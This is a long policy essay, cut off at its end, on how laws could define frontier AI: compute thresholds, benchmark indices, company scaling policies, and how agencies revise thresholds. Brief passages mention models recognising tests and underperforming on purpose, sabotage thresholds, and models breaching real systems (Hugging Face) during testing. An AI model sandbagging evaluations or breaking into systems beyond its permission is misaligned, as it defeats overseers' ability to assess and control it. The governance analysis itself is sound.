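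Small additions to training can also have large effects. Ho estimates that training early reasoning models to work through a problem before answering improved their results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Including every operation in the total would not solve this, because one operation spent on reasoning practice can improve a model as much as many spent on ordinary text.

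### Whether compute still tracks capability

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls three assumptions behind the EU threshold problematic: that compute can be reliably measured or reported, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will stay useful. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) goes further and argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Ansari points to longer reasoning, software that lets models use tools and act as agents, and compression that lets strong models run on ordinary computers.

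OpenAI's recent history supports this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on improving a smaller model after pre-training. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an even clearer case, since it is probably stronger than Grok-3, which was trained with about 47 times as much compute.

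These examples show that compute can't rank models that are close together in size, or models from different years. They say less about large differences among models of the same period. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger runs clearly predict text better, though they find that compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. Comparisons among the leading models will always make compute look weak, because those models all have a great deal of it and differ mainly in other ways. (Epoch AI's inferred figures can't settle the argument, since they assume the very link between compute and performance that is in dispute.)

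The exceptions matter for a legal trigger if they change who is covered. One estimate is that GPT-5 took a fifth of Grok 4's compute, or around 10^26 operations. That is well above the EU threshold, but it is much less clear whether GPT-5 exceeds the American states' threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, and if GPT-5 used less than that, it falls below the states' threshold. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is right.

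The more serious failures are capable models well below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, although its training took only 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. It is debatable whether ESM3 is dangerous enough to be designated, but any danger would come from its biological training data, which a threshold set for language models does not account for. ESM3 would easily have exceeded the separate biological threshold in President Biden's executive order.

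### Whether compute works as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these limits. They want to use compute to select models for a closer look, and they value it because it leaves small developers alone. Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and rely on designation for exceptions. Ansari rejects compute as a measure of capability but also considers it useful as a pre-screen.

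Describing the threshold as a filter fits the proposal better than the law. In the EU, all the systemic-risk duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider wins an exception. Inflection-2 was trained in 2023 with 10^25 operations. A company that repeated that training run with a slightly larger dataset would take on all these duties for a model far behind the current field. If the threshold is only a filter, regulators should look more closely at a model before the expensive duties apply.

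The claim about small developers has held up well so far. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, including Google, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed need about 7 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up could afford this, but most university groups could not.

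This protection will weaken as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. If rental prices fall at the matching rate, the same run would cost about $4 million three years from now. A fixed threshold would then cover smaller companies even if their models were no more advanced relative to the field.

Meanwhile, developers below the threshold are getting more capable. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year, including through open models that run on a personal computer. The small developers that the threshold's defenders want to spare are therefore increasingly able to build the models that its critics worry it will miss.

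A regulator who mainly wants to learn about new capabilities early can tolerate this gap if those capabilities still appear first in very large runs. Lowering the threshold won't help much a regulator who wants safeguards on every dangerous model, because a threshold low enough to catch the efficient models would also catch a great many harmless ones.

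## Capability tests as legal triggers

A law could impose duties when a model reaches a given result in a test, but none does so yet. Ansari reviewed the existing regimes and found that all of them use training compute. The leading developers base their own safety policies on capability. OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, does not depend on the legal compute thresholds, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the law, uses them.

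Four things could replace compute in a law:

- a score on one benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems
- an index that combines several benchmarks
- a test for one dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers
- a finding by experts who weigh all the evidence, as in the EU's designation procedure

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank compute, general benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests in increasing order of both expense and faithfulness to the real concern. An expert finding can draw on the most evidence, but developers can't predict it, which is the usual weakness of an open standard.

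### From a test score to a legal duty

Turning a test into a legal trigger takes seven steps:

1. Choose the ability that matters.
2. Choose problems that stand in for it.
3. Decide how to run the model, including its instructions, its tools and how many attempts it gets.
4. Run the test and mark the answers.
5. Combine the scores, if there are several.
6. Compare the result with a cutoff.
7. Decide whether crossing the cutoff settles the matter or only creates a presumption that the developer can contest.

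Step 4 and the arithmetic in steps 5 and 6 are largely mechanical. Everything else needs judgement, including the weights and the cutoff. A compute threshold also involves choices, such as which stages of training to count, but fewer.

### The Joint Research Centre proposal

Under the AI Act, regulators should evaluate high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released six outside studies on how to apply this part of the Act. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a formula for identifying these capabilities. Their advice does not bind the Commission.

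They tested 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert over half an hour, MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most:

index = 2.60 × K + 3.27 × S + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × P − 5.25

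K, S, M and P are the shares of correct answers on the knowledge, science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on them, for a combined score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues used 0.99 as their cutoff, but only as an illustration.

This index and the EU's compute threshold classify some models differently. Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU threshold, but its index of 1.11 is above the cutoff. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly five times as much compute, but its index is only 0.52.

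The choice of reference model matters much more than the statistical method. Once the scores are on a common scale, the four benchmarks have almost equal weights, so a simple average would rank the models in nearly the same order. But nine of the 33 models reach the cutoff when GPT-4o is the reference, and only two do when it is o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model in the same table. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o.

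They also tested the ranking by adding random errors of about 5 percentage points to every score, and about 96 percent of pairs of models stayed in the same order. The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly stable, but a legal trigger depends on the few models near the cutoff. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and four more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it over the cutoff.

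A worse error came from the test set-up. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, finished 31st of 33, behind a small Llama model from 2023, because it kept using up its token allowance before it gave an answer. A regulator who relied on such a table would have exempted R1. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the failure and call the exercise a proof of concept.

To save money, they propose testing in stages. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The most expensive tests, in which a model works as an agent on software and machine-learning tasks, come last. They would also update the benchmarks, the cutoff and the instructions every six months.

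A developer might train its model to fail the test, or test it half-heartedly. The proposal would forbid training on the test questions, and if the regulator got a much better score with the same method, the regulator's score would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would see them. This safeguard is limited, since a company can advertise its results on other benchmarks, and a model that it uses only internally has no customers.

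A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), argues that high capability is not the same as high risk. A model with middling general scores might still help somebody carry out a cyberattack. Vanschoren would therefore add a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test for particular harms. Safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many are narrow, and many contain questions written by a language model.

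### How tests lose their value

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

A test can also become unreliable before models master it. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Only four months earlier, the Joint Research Centre had published its proposal, which included part of SWE-bench Verified in its list of suggested benchmarks.

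Saturation is most harmful to a trigger defined relative to the most advanced models, like the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. When every leading model scores about 97 percent, the test can't show which are the most advanced. A trigger fixed at 50 percent would still work, because it only has to separate models above that score from models below it. Leaked questions undermine both kinds of trigger, because a weak model that has memorised the answers can score highly.

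Even deciding when to retire a test takes judgement. Hobbhahn and colleagues would call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. By that rule, FrontierMath Tier 4 was still usable at 97.6 percent, although Epoch AI had given up on it. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum when some questions are faulty.

### A trigger on the Epoch Capabilities Index

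An index made from many benchmarks can outlast any one of them, because new tests can replace old ones while the scale continues. The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November 2026, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. For a trigger fixed at 160,

years behind the frontier = (174 − 160) ÷ 14 = 1

If the trend continues, the record will be about 188 in November 2027 and 202 a year later, so the trigger will be two years behind the record and then three. At first the trigger covers only developers within a year of the leaders, but by late 2028 it will also cover those three years behind.

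This is drift in coverage. Drift in meaning is a much smaller problem than it is with compute, because a score of 160 should represent about the same general ability in 2028 as it does now, even if developers need far less compute to reach it. But Epoch AI could re-estimate the scale, and giving a private organisation control over a legal trigger also raises legal questions.

A lawmaker who wants to cover only the frontier would have to raise the trigger by about 14 points a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. A trigger of 160 matches that definition now, but it would have to rise to about 174 by next November to still match it.

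A lawmaker who cares about the ability itself would leave the trigger at 160 and accept the growing caseload. That caseload would soon include small developers that compute thresholds have not covered so far, because a capability trigger would apply to them once their models reached 160.

The index is also less precise than a single score makes it look. An error of 3 points, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

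### Thresholds in company policies

The leading developers mostly define their thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, has four:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
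- People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI could automate the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

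On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the level.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the framework's 2025 revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond if a model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds.

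Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In September 2025 it narrowed the definitions of these levels to cover only the threats that need the strictest treatment, and added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

OpenAI had gone the other way on manipulation in its 2025 revision, moving persuasion out of the framework and into its usage rules and misuse investigations. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, while an unnamed safety researcher thought the usage rules were a reasonable place for it. Two leading developers thus disagreed about whether manipulation needs a threshold, and each could decide for itself.

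### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed repeatedly, and the company has published a reason for most of the changes.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | Such AI could improve faster than people can assess the risks |
| March 2025 | Splits it into automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which safeguards each level requires |
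| February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy; the threshold now refers to two years of progress in one | The safety of the world depends on all developers, not one |
| April 2026 | Specifies that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, not that researchers must be twice as productive | Readers found the wording unclear |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing | The existing trend might then simply continue |

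In the current version, a company's models cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a major reason. In Anthropic's example of doubling, compute and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, which together make a 9-fold improvement. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. On the Epoch index, if the normal pace is 14 points a year, double that pace would be about 28.

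The April and July revisions of 2026 mostly settled ambiguities, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February rewrite changed much more, and it left out the lower of the two research thresholds. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that lower threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

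The rewrite also weakened the consequence. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and commits Anthropic to delay only in certain circumstances. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

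The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. Losing the lower threshold by itself made less practical difference than this reaction suggests. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, and the company had already promised sabotage reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The critics have the stronger argument about the promise to pause, because a company that can withdraw a commitment when it becomes inconvenient is not bound by it as it would be by a statute.

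### Effort, timing and who runs the tests

A test result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model breaks into a computer in 20 percent of attempts. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 percent

Two testers could correctly report rates of 20 percent and 89 percent for the same model if they tested it under different conditions. A legal test therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. If the budget is too small, the test will miss what a determined attacker could do.

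Anthropic found such gaps in its own work. In its 2024 review, it admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, having used the extra time to improve them. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing.

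A successful break-in proves that the model can do it, but a failure may only show that the tester didn't try hard enough. Models may also learn to recognise tests and underperform on purpose. It therefore matters whether a duty begins when somebody proves the ability or when the developer can't rule it out. In August 2026, OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule the ability out, more than three weeks before it confirmed the result.

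Tests also come late, so a model can do harm before anyone has enough results to classify it. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it learned that the model might be Critical. Axios reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic found its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

One proposal would give an earlier signal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers base shared limits on *perplexity*, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and developers can track it throughout pre-training:

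perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

The loss for a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A better model has lower perplexity.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 400 each. One divides the passage into 200 tokens, so its average loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. The other uses 250 tokens, so its average is 1.6 and its perplexity is 5.0. Regulators could fix this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead. O'Shei also objects that predicting text well does not show what a model will do with access to real systems, and this objection is harder to answer.

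A week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) quotes the essay's demand that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing "successive capability thresholds", but dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal has no agreed number and no one to enforce one, so it is still far from a legal trigger.

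Developers also run most of these tests on their own models. Toh and Jain consider this fast but unverified, and would give the decision to an independent body. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a small step in that direction, a pilot from November 2026 in which four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. These organisations still depend on OpenAI for access, unlike a regulator with a legal right to test.

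### Whether capability is still the better measure

Despite these measurement problems, supporters of capability triggers can point out that capability is more directly related to the danger than compute is. Astra's cybersecurity tests identified a particular threat and led OpenAI to tighten its security. A count of training operations could not have shown whether Astra was unusually good at hacking or at chemistry.

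*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that tests miss dangers nobody has thought to look for, so it would keep compute as the trigger and use tests to adjust the threshold. This works only if models trained with similar compute have similar abilities, and Qwen and Llama show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Toh and Jain would instead put a model in the highest tier that any one measure indicates, so that a low compute figure could not cancel a dangerous test result.

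A law that used both compute and capability tests could also require stronger evidence to exempt a model than to regulate one. One verified demonstration of a dangerous ability would be enough to impose duties on a model below the compute threshold. To exempt a model above it, a developer would need more than one test that found no such ability, such as repeated failures to elicit one by independent testers with the tools, time and compute of a serious attacker.

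## Which revision methods suit AI triggers

The largest AI training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so a compute threshold can go out of date while an agency is still changing it. Erben and colleagues describe three ways for a regulator to keep up:

- tie the threshold to the largest training runs, for example at a tenth of the biggest one known
- review the number at fixed intervals, such as once or twice a year
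- give a permanent expert body the job of watching the field and changing the number when the evidence calls for it

They tentatively prefer the expert body. Its staff would follow the field all year, notice trends that a committee meeting only occasionally would miss, and become good at judging what a change in training methods means for the threshold. Their summary recommends reviews twice a year, which an expert body could provide if it had to report on set dates.

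A legislature could also let the regulator name individual models, limit the regulator's power to a range of numbers, put an expiry date on the number, or use compute only to decide which models need testing. The table compares all seven methods on five tests. "Speed" is relative to the yearly growth in compute.

| Method | Speed | Legal authority | Predictability for developers | Resistance to influence | If nobody acts |
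|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to the largest runs | High | Formula in the law | Low, unless fixed for a period | Low with one run, better with several | The number keeps moving |
| Review at fixed intervals | High at six months, low at five years | Express power to change the number | High | Medium | The old number stays, but outsiders may be able to sue |
| Ongoing expert assessment | Potentially high | Express power to change the number | Medium | Medium | The old number stays |
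| Designate named models | High for one model, low for many | Express power over single cases | Low | Medium | The model stays exempt |
| Delegated power within a range | High until the number reaches the limit | Express power, easier to defend | High | High against large changes | The old number stays |
| Expiry date with a fallback | Low but certain | Fallback in the law | High | Depends on whom the fallback favours | The fallback applies |
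| Compute prompts tests, results settle duties | Less speed needed | Power over the number and the tests | High for testing, medium for duties | Low if developers test themselves | More models need testing |

### Tying the threshold to the largest runs

Kumar and Manning describe a practical version of this method. At the start of each quarter, the regulator looks up how much compute the largest training run so far has used. For the next three months, the rule covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of that compute. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25. If somebody finished a run of 2 × 10^27 operations in February, the threshold would stay the same until April and then rise to 2 × 10^26.

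They forecast that such a rule would catch about 15 new models a year through 2028, while the fixed EU threshold would catch nearly 50 in 2028 alone. A regulator could use that forecast to plan staffing, but only roughly, because its 90 percent ranges run from 6 to 35 models a year. The same rule would have caught 7, 19, 16 and 11 models in each year from 2020 to 2023, respectively.

Like the merger threshold, this threshold changes without anyone having to decide to change it. However, it needs reliable data, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, existing laws depend on companies' own compute figures. A regulator can check a figure by estimating compute with both methods, but the two estimates can differ by a factor of two.

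Developers would also find it hard to plan. A large training run takes two to six months, so it could start below one quarter's threshold and finish above a later quarter's. The law could solve this by applying the threshold in force when training began.

Erben and colleagues worry that all three of their methods are open to strategic disclosure, in which a company reveals information selectively to move the threshold. If a company announced a run of 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise tenfold to 5 × 10^26, and new models below that level, including the company's own, would not be covered. Such a run would cost about $7 billion at $2 per chip-hour, but a company could announce one at no cost without doing it. A company could also hide a large run to keep the threshold low and its smaller competitors covered. The regulator can limit both tactics by counting only runs it has verified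 and by following the trend across several large runs, so that no single company moves the threshold far.

Verification doesn't correct for efficiency gains. If dangerous models come to need less compute while the largest training runs keep growing, the formula raises the threshold when it should lower it.

A formula based on relative capability has a different weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all models widely deployed for at least a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a definition like this could cover very few systems if progress slows. Hardly any new model would then beat the previous year's best, but the new models would be no less dangerous.

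### Reviews and the six-month case

A number set at a review has to work until the next one, so the regulator must allow for growth in between. Erben and colleagues give the example of reviews every six months, during which the largest runs roughly double:

growth between reviews = g^(m ÷ 12)

Here g is yearly growth and m is the number of months. If g is 4, six months gives exactly 2, and if g is 5, it gives 2.2.

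Suppose the regulator wants to cover models within a factor of ten of the largest run, which is now 5 × 10^26. The right threshold is 5 × 10^25 today and 10^26 in six months. If the regulator picks today's number, it will cover too many models by the end of the six months. If it picks the later number, it will at first exempt models with almost a fifth of the largest run's compute. A number in the middle, about 7 × 10^25, is never more than 1.4 times too high or too low. With yearly reviews, a middle number chosen the same way would be wrong by up to a factor of 2, and with five-yearly reviews like those for air quality, by up to a factor of 32.

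The time it takes to adopt a number matters as much as the interval between revisions. In the EU, Parliament and the Council have up to six months to object to the Commission's choice. A number chosen in January might therefore apply only from July until the following January. The largest training runs would double before it took effect and double again while it applied, so the Commission would have to allow for fourfold growth.

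A threshold that rises with projected growth can also outpace actual training runs. Suppose a regulator had set its threshold at a tenth of Grok 4's training compute in July 2025 and doubled it every six months. By January 2027 the threshold would reach 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the largest publicly known run, and would cover almost no models. The regulator should therefore check its projection against actual runs at each review. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds, so that developers can plan and the regulator can still change course.

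Fixed review dates help developers plan, but they also let a company time its announcements or the end of a training run to suit the review. An expert body that can act at any time avoids this problem, but its changes are harder to predict. A developer could also manipulate it more subtly, by showing the experts an impressive small model that it has no plan to release and persuading them to lower the threshold, which would impose duties on its competitors. Experts should give such a demonstration little weight unless they can test the model themselves.

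The expert body does worst on the last test, because without a deadline it can put off a decision indefinitely and nobody can easily take it to court. The EU's AI Office and its scientific panel are already close to such a body, yet the threshold is still 10^25. Erben and colleagues' preference for an expert body is sound if the law also requires the body to publish a reasoned decision twice a year, even when it decides to change nothing.

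### Designation, ranges and fallback numbers

Designation is the quickest way to deal with a single model that the threshold misses. But the developer can't use a formula to predict it, and may suspect that a better-connected rival was spared. Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal reduce both problems. They also take staff time, so if a regulator needs to designate dozens of models a year, its threshold is poorly set.

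The same process can also exempt harmless models above the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting technically expert regulators grant such exemptions quickly. Arnold and Bernardo list the details a law would have to settle, such as who decides, whether the developer must supply evidence, and whether the exemption is permanent. A temporary exemption seems wiser, because new tools or further training can make a harmless model dangerous.

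A statute can address the concern that an agency will stretch the law by limiting the agency's delegated power to a range. For example, it could start the threshold at 10^26 and let the agency move it anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27. But if the agency raised the threshold fivefold a year, it would reach the upper limit in about 17 months and need a new law. An upper limit of 10^28 would last nearly three years. A limit on how much the agency can change the threshold each year, say by a factor of three, would last longer and protect developers from surprises just as well.

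An expiry date is useful when the law says what replaces the number, so that a deadlock can't end the duties. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, the original threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force after January 2027 until a state agency adopted a new one. That would have avoided a gap in coverage but given the agency little reason to hurry. As with the cash report, if the fallback were higher, people worried about dangerous models would have to press for a decision, and if it were lower, developers would.

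### Using compute to decide which models need testing

Like other defences of compute thresholds, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treats compute as a reason for closer scrutiny. A law could build on this with two triggers. If a model crossed a compute threshold, its developer would have to notify the regulator, protect the model from theft and have it tested. The test results would then determine whether the expensive duties, such as independent audits, apply.

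To illustrate the advantage with invented figures, suppose that 100 models exceed the compute threshold and 10 of them are dangerous. Testing costs $200,000 per model, and the full duties cost $5 million.

| | Full duties for every model above the line | Testing first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | – | $20 million |
| Full duties | $500 million | $50 million |
| Total | $500 million | $70 million |

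If the regulator lowers the compute threshold to catch efficient models and brings in 300 more, all harmless, the added cost is $60 million with testing first and $1.5 billion without it. Testing first therefore makes an error in the compute threshold much less costly, so the regulator can set it low and revise it less often.

The saving depends on good tests. If they miss two of the ten dangerous models, those two go without the full safeguards. The regulator should therefore control the tests or appoint the testers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't. Dangerous models below the compute threshold would still need designation or a separate trigger, like the biological one in President Biden's executive order.

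Drafters have to be careful about how they join two triggers. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations *or* enough compute to be expected to match a model trained with that much in 2024. The second test was meant to catch later, more efficient models, so the bill's coverage would have widened as efficiency improved. The final version dropped that test and covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so its coverage would have narrowed as computing became cheaper.

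The earlier version also relied on a performance level that nobody could have measured, because no publicly known model had exceeded 10^26 operations in 2024. A capability comparison should name an existing model, as in the EU study that used GPT-4o.

### Legal limits on agencies

US federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the effect with the Department of Energy's 2010 definition of "small electric motor", which included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. A court found the statute unclear and accepted the department's definition. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better, unless Congress had clearly told the department to define the term.

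If Congress wants an agency to set or change an AI threshold, it should say so expressly, and say whether the agency may also change what the threshold measures. Permission to update a compute figure might not cover a switch to test scores, and Bommasani and colleagues stress that regulators will need to replace metrics as well as numbers.

A very broad power to revise a trigger could be challenged in court. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, though the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. The Court also expects clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks defining frontier AI could count as such a decision in some contexts. The power would be easier to defend if the statute stated its purpose and set a range of permitted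 numbers.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a capability-based definition and update it regularly, in consultation with industry. This would give the work to people who understand the models. To make the definition binding, Congress would have to say so in law and specify the procedure for changing it.

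Rulemaking procedure can use up most of the time that a faster revision method is supposed to save. A federal agency normally publishes a proposal, collects comments and answers them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review of an important rule typically adds several more months. If a revision took two years, the largest training runs would grow 16- to 25-fold in that time. Congress can set a deadline or shorten the comment period by statute, and agencies can sometimes skip steps for good cause.

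These limits apply to Congress and federal agencies. California, New York and Illinois have their own constitutions and rules on what a legislature may delegate, so a state that wants to give an agency this power has to check its own.

Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter XI*, the Commission holds its power over the threshold for five years from August 2024. It must report on that power nine months before the period ends, and the power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under *Article 97 exercise of the delegation*, either of them can also revoke it at any time. This lets European lawmakers delegate more freely than the US Congress, which would normally need a new law to take a power back, and the president could veto that law.

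### Limits on private indices

A trigger on the Epoch Capabilities Index would let a private organisation, Epoch AI, change which companies the law covered by revising its scale.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled on the related question of whether the Federal Communications Commission had handed government power to a private company, as challengers argued. The agency charges telecom companies to fund cheaper phone and internet service, and the private company prepares the projections behind the charge. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because the agency kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. Justice Elena Kagan answered the challengers that the agency itself endorses the final projections, SCOTUSblog reports.

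This suggests that a regulator could use a private index by adopting a particular version, publishing the method and deciding for itself whether to accept each later version. A law that automatically adopted every future version would be much riskier. But an adopted version can become outdated. OSHA copied the 1968 edition of a private list of exposure limits and was left with the old numbers. The regulator therefore needs a deadline for considering each new version.

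### Whether lowering should be as easy as raising

Unlike raising a threshold, which frees companies from duties, lowering it imposes duties on companies that had planned to stay exempt. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because they fear that doing so would cover many older models. They would rather deal with efficient models by other means.

Their caution about lowering thresholds makes sense for compute, because compute is a poor way to find efficient models, but it is dangerous as a general rule. If regulators can easily raise a number but hardly ever lower it, mistaken increases will usually stay. The companies that a threshold covers have good reason to ask for increases, while the people who would benefit from a lower one are scattered and mostly unaware of it.

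Raising and lowering the threshold should require the same standard of evidence, but the timing can differ. An increase can take effect at once, because nobody needs time to prepare for fewer duties. A decrease should come with about six months' notice, the length of a long training run. If a model is too dangerous to leave uncovered for six months, the regulator can designate it individually.

### Older models

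If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 operations, Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25, would fall below it. The law would have to specify whether the duties for such models end. Ending them all would save money on models that regulators understand well. But people may still be using those models, and criminals could misuse them even when newer ones are available.

US chemical law offers a precedent for treating new things more strictly. A company needs permission to make a chemical that isn't on the EPA's list of substances already in use. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a definition of "frontier model" could work similarly, excluding models once regulators are familiar with them. But familiarity doesn't establish safety. The EPA's original list of about 60,000 chemicals included asbestos, and most of the chemicals on it had never gone through a review like the one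 new chemicals faced.

Ending the duties one at a time is more sensible. Repeated testing can stop once a model is far less capable than the leading models and has a clean record. Incident reporting should continue as long as people use the model, because it takes little work when nothing goes wrong. Developers should also keep protecting the weights, unless they have published them, as Meta did with Llama.

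When a threshold falls, an older model may come under the law for the first time. Its developer can still test it and report incidents, but can no longer assess the risks before training. For such a model, the law should require only what the developer can still do.

### Who pays for mistakes
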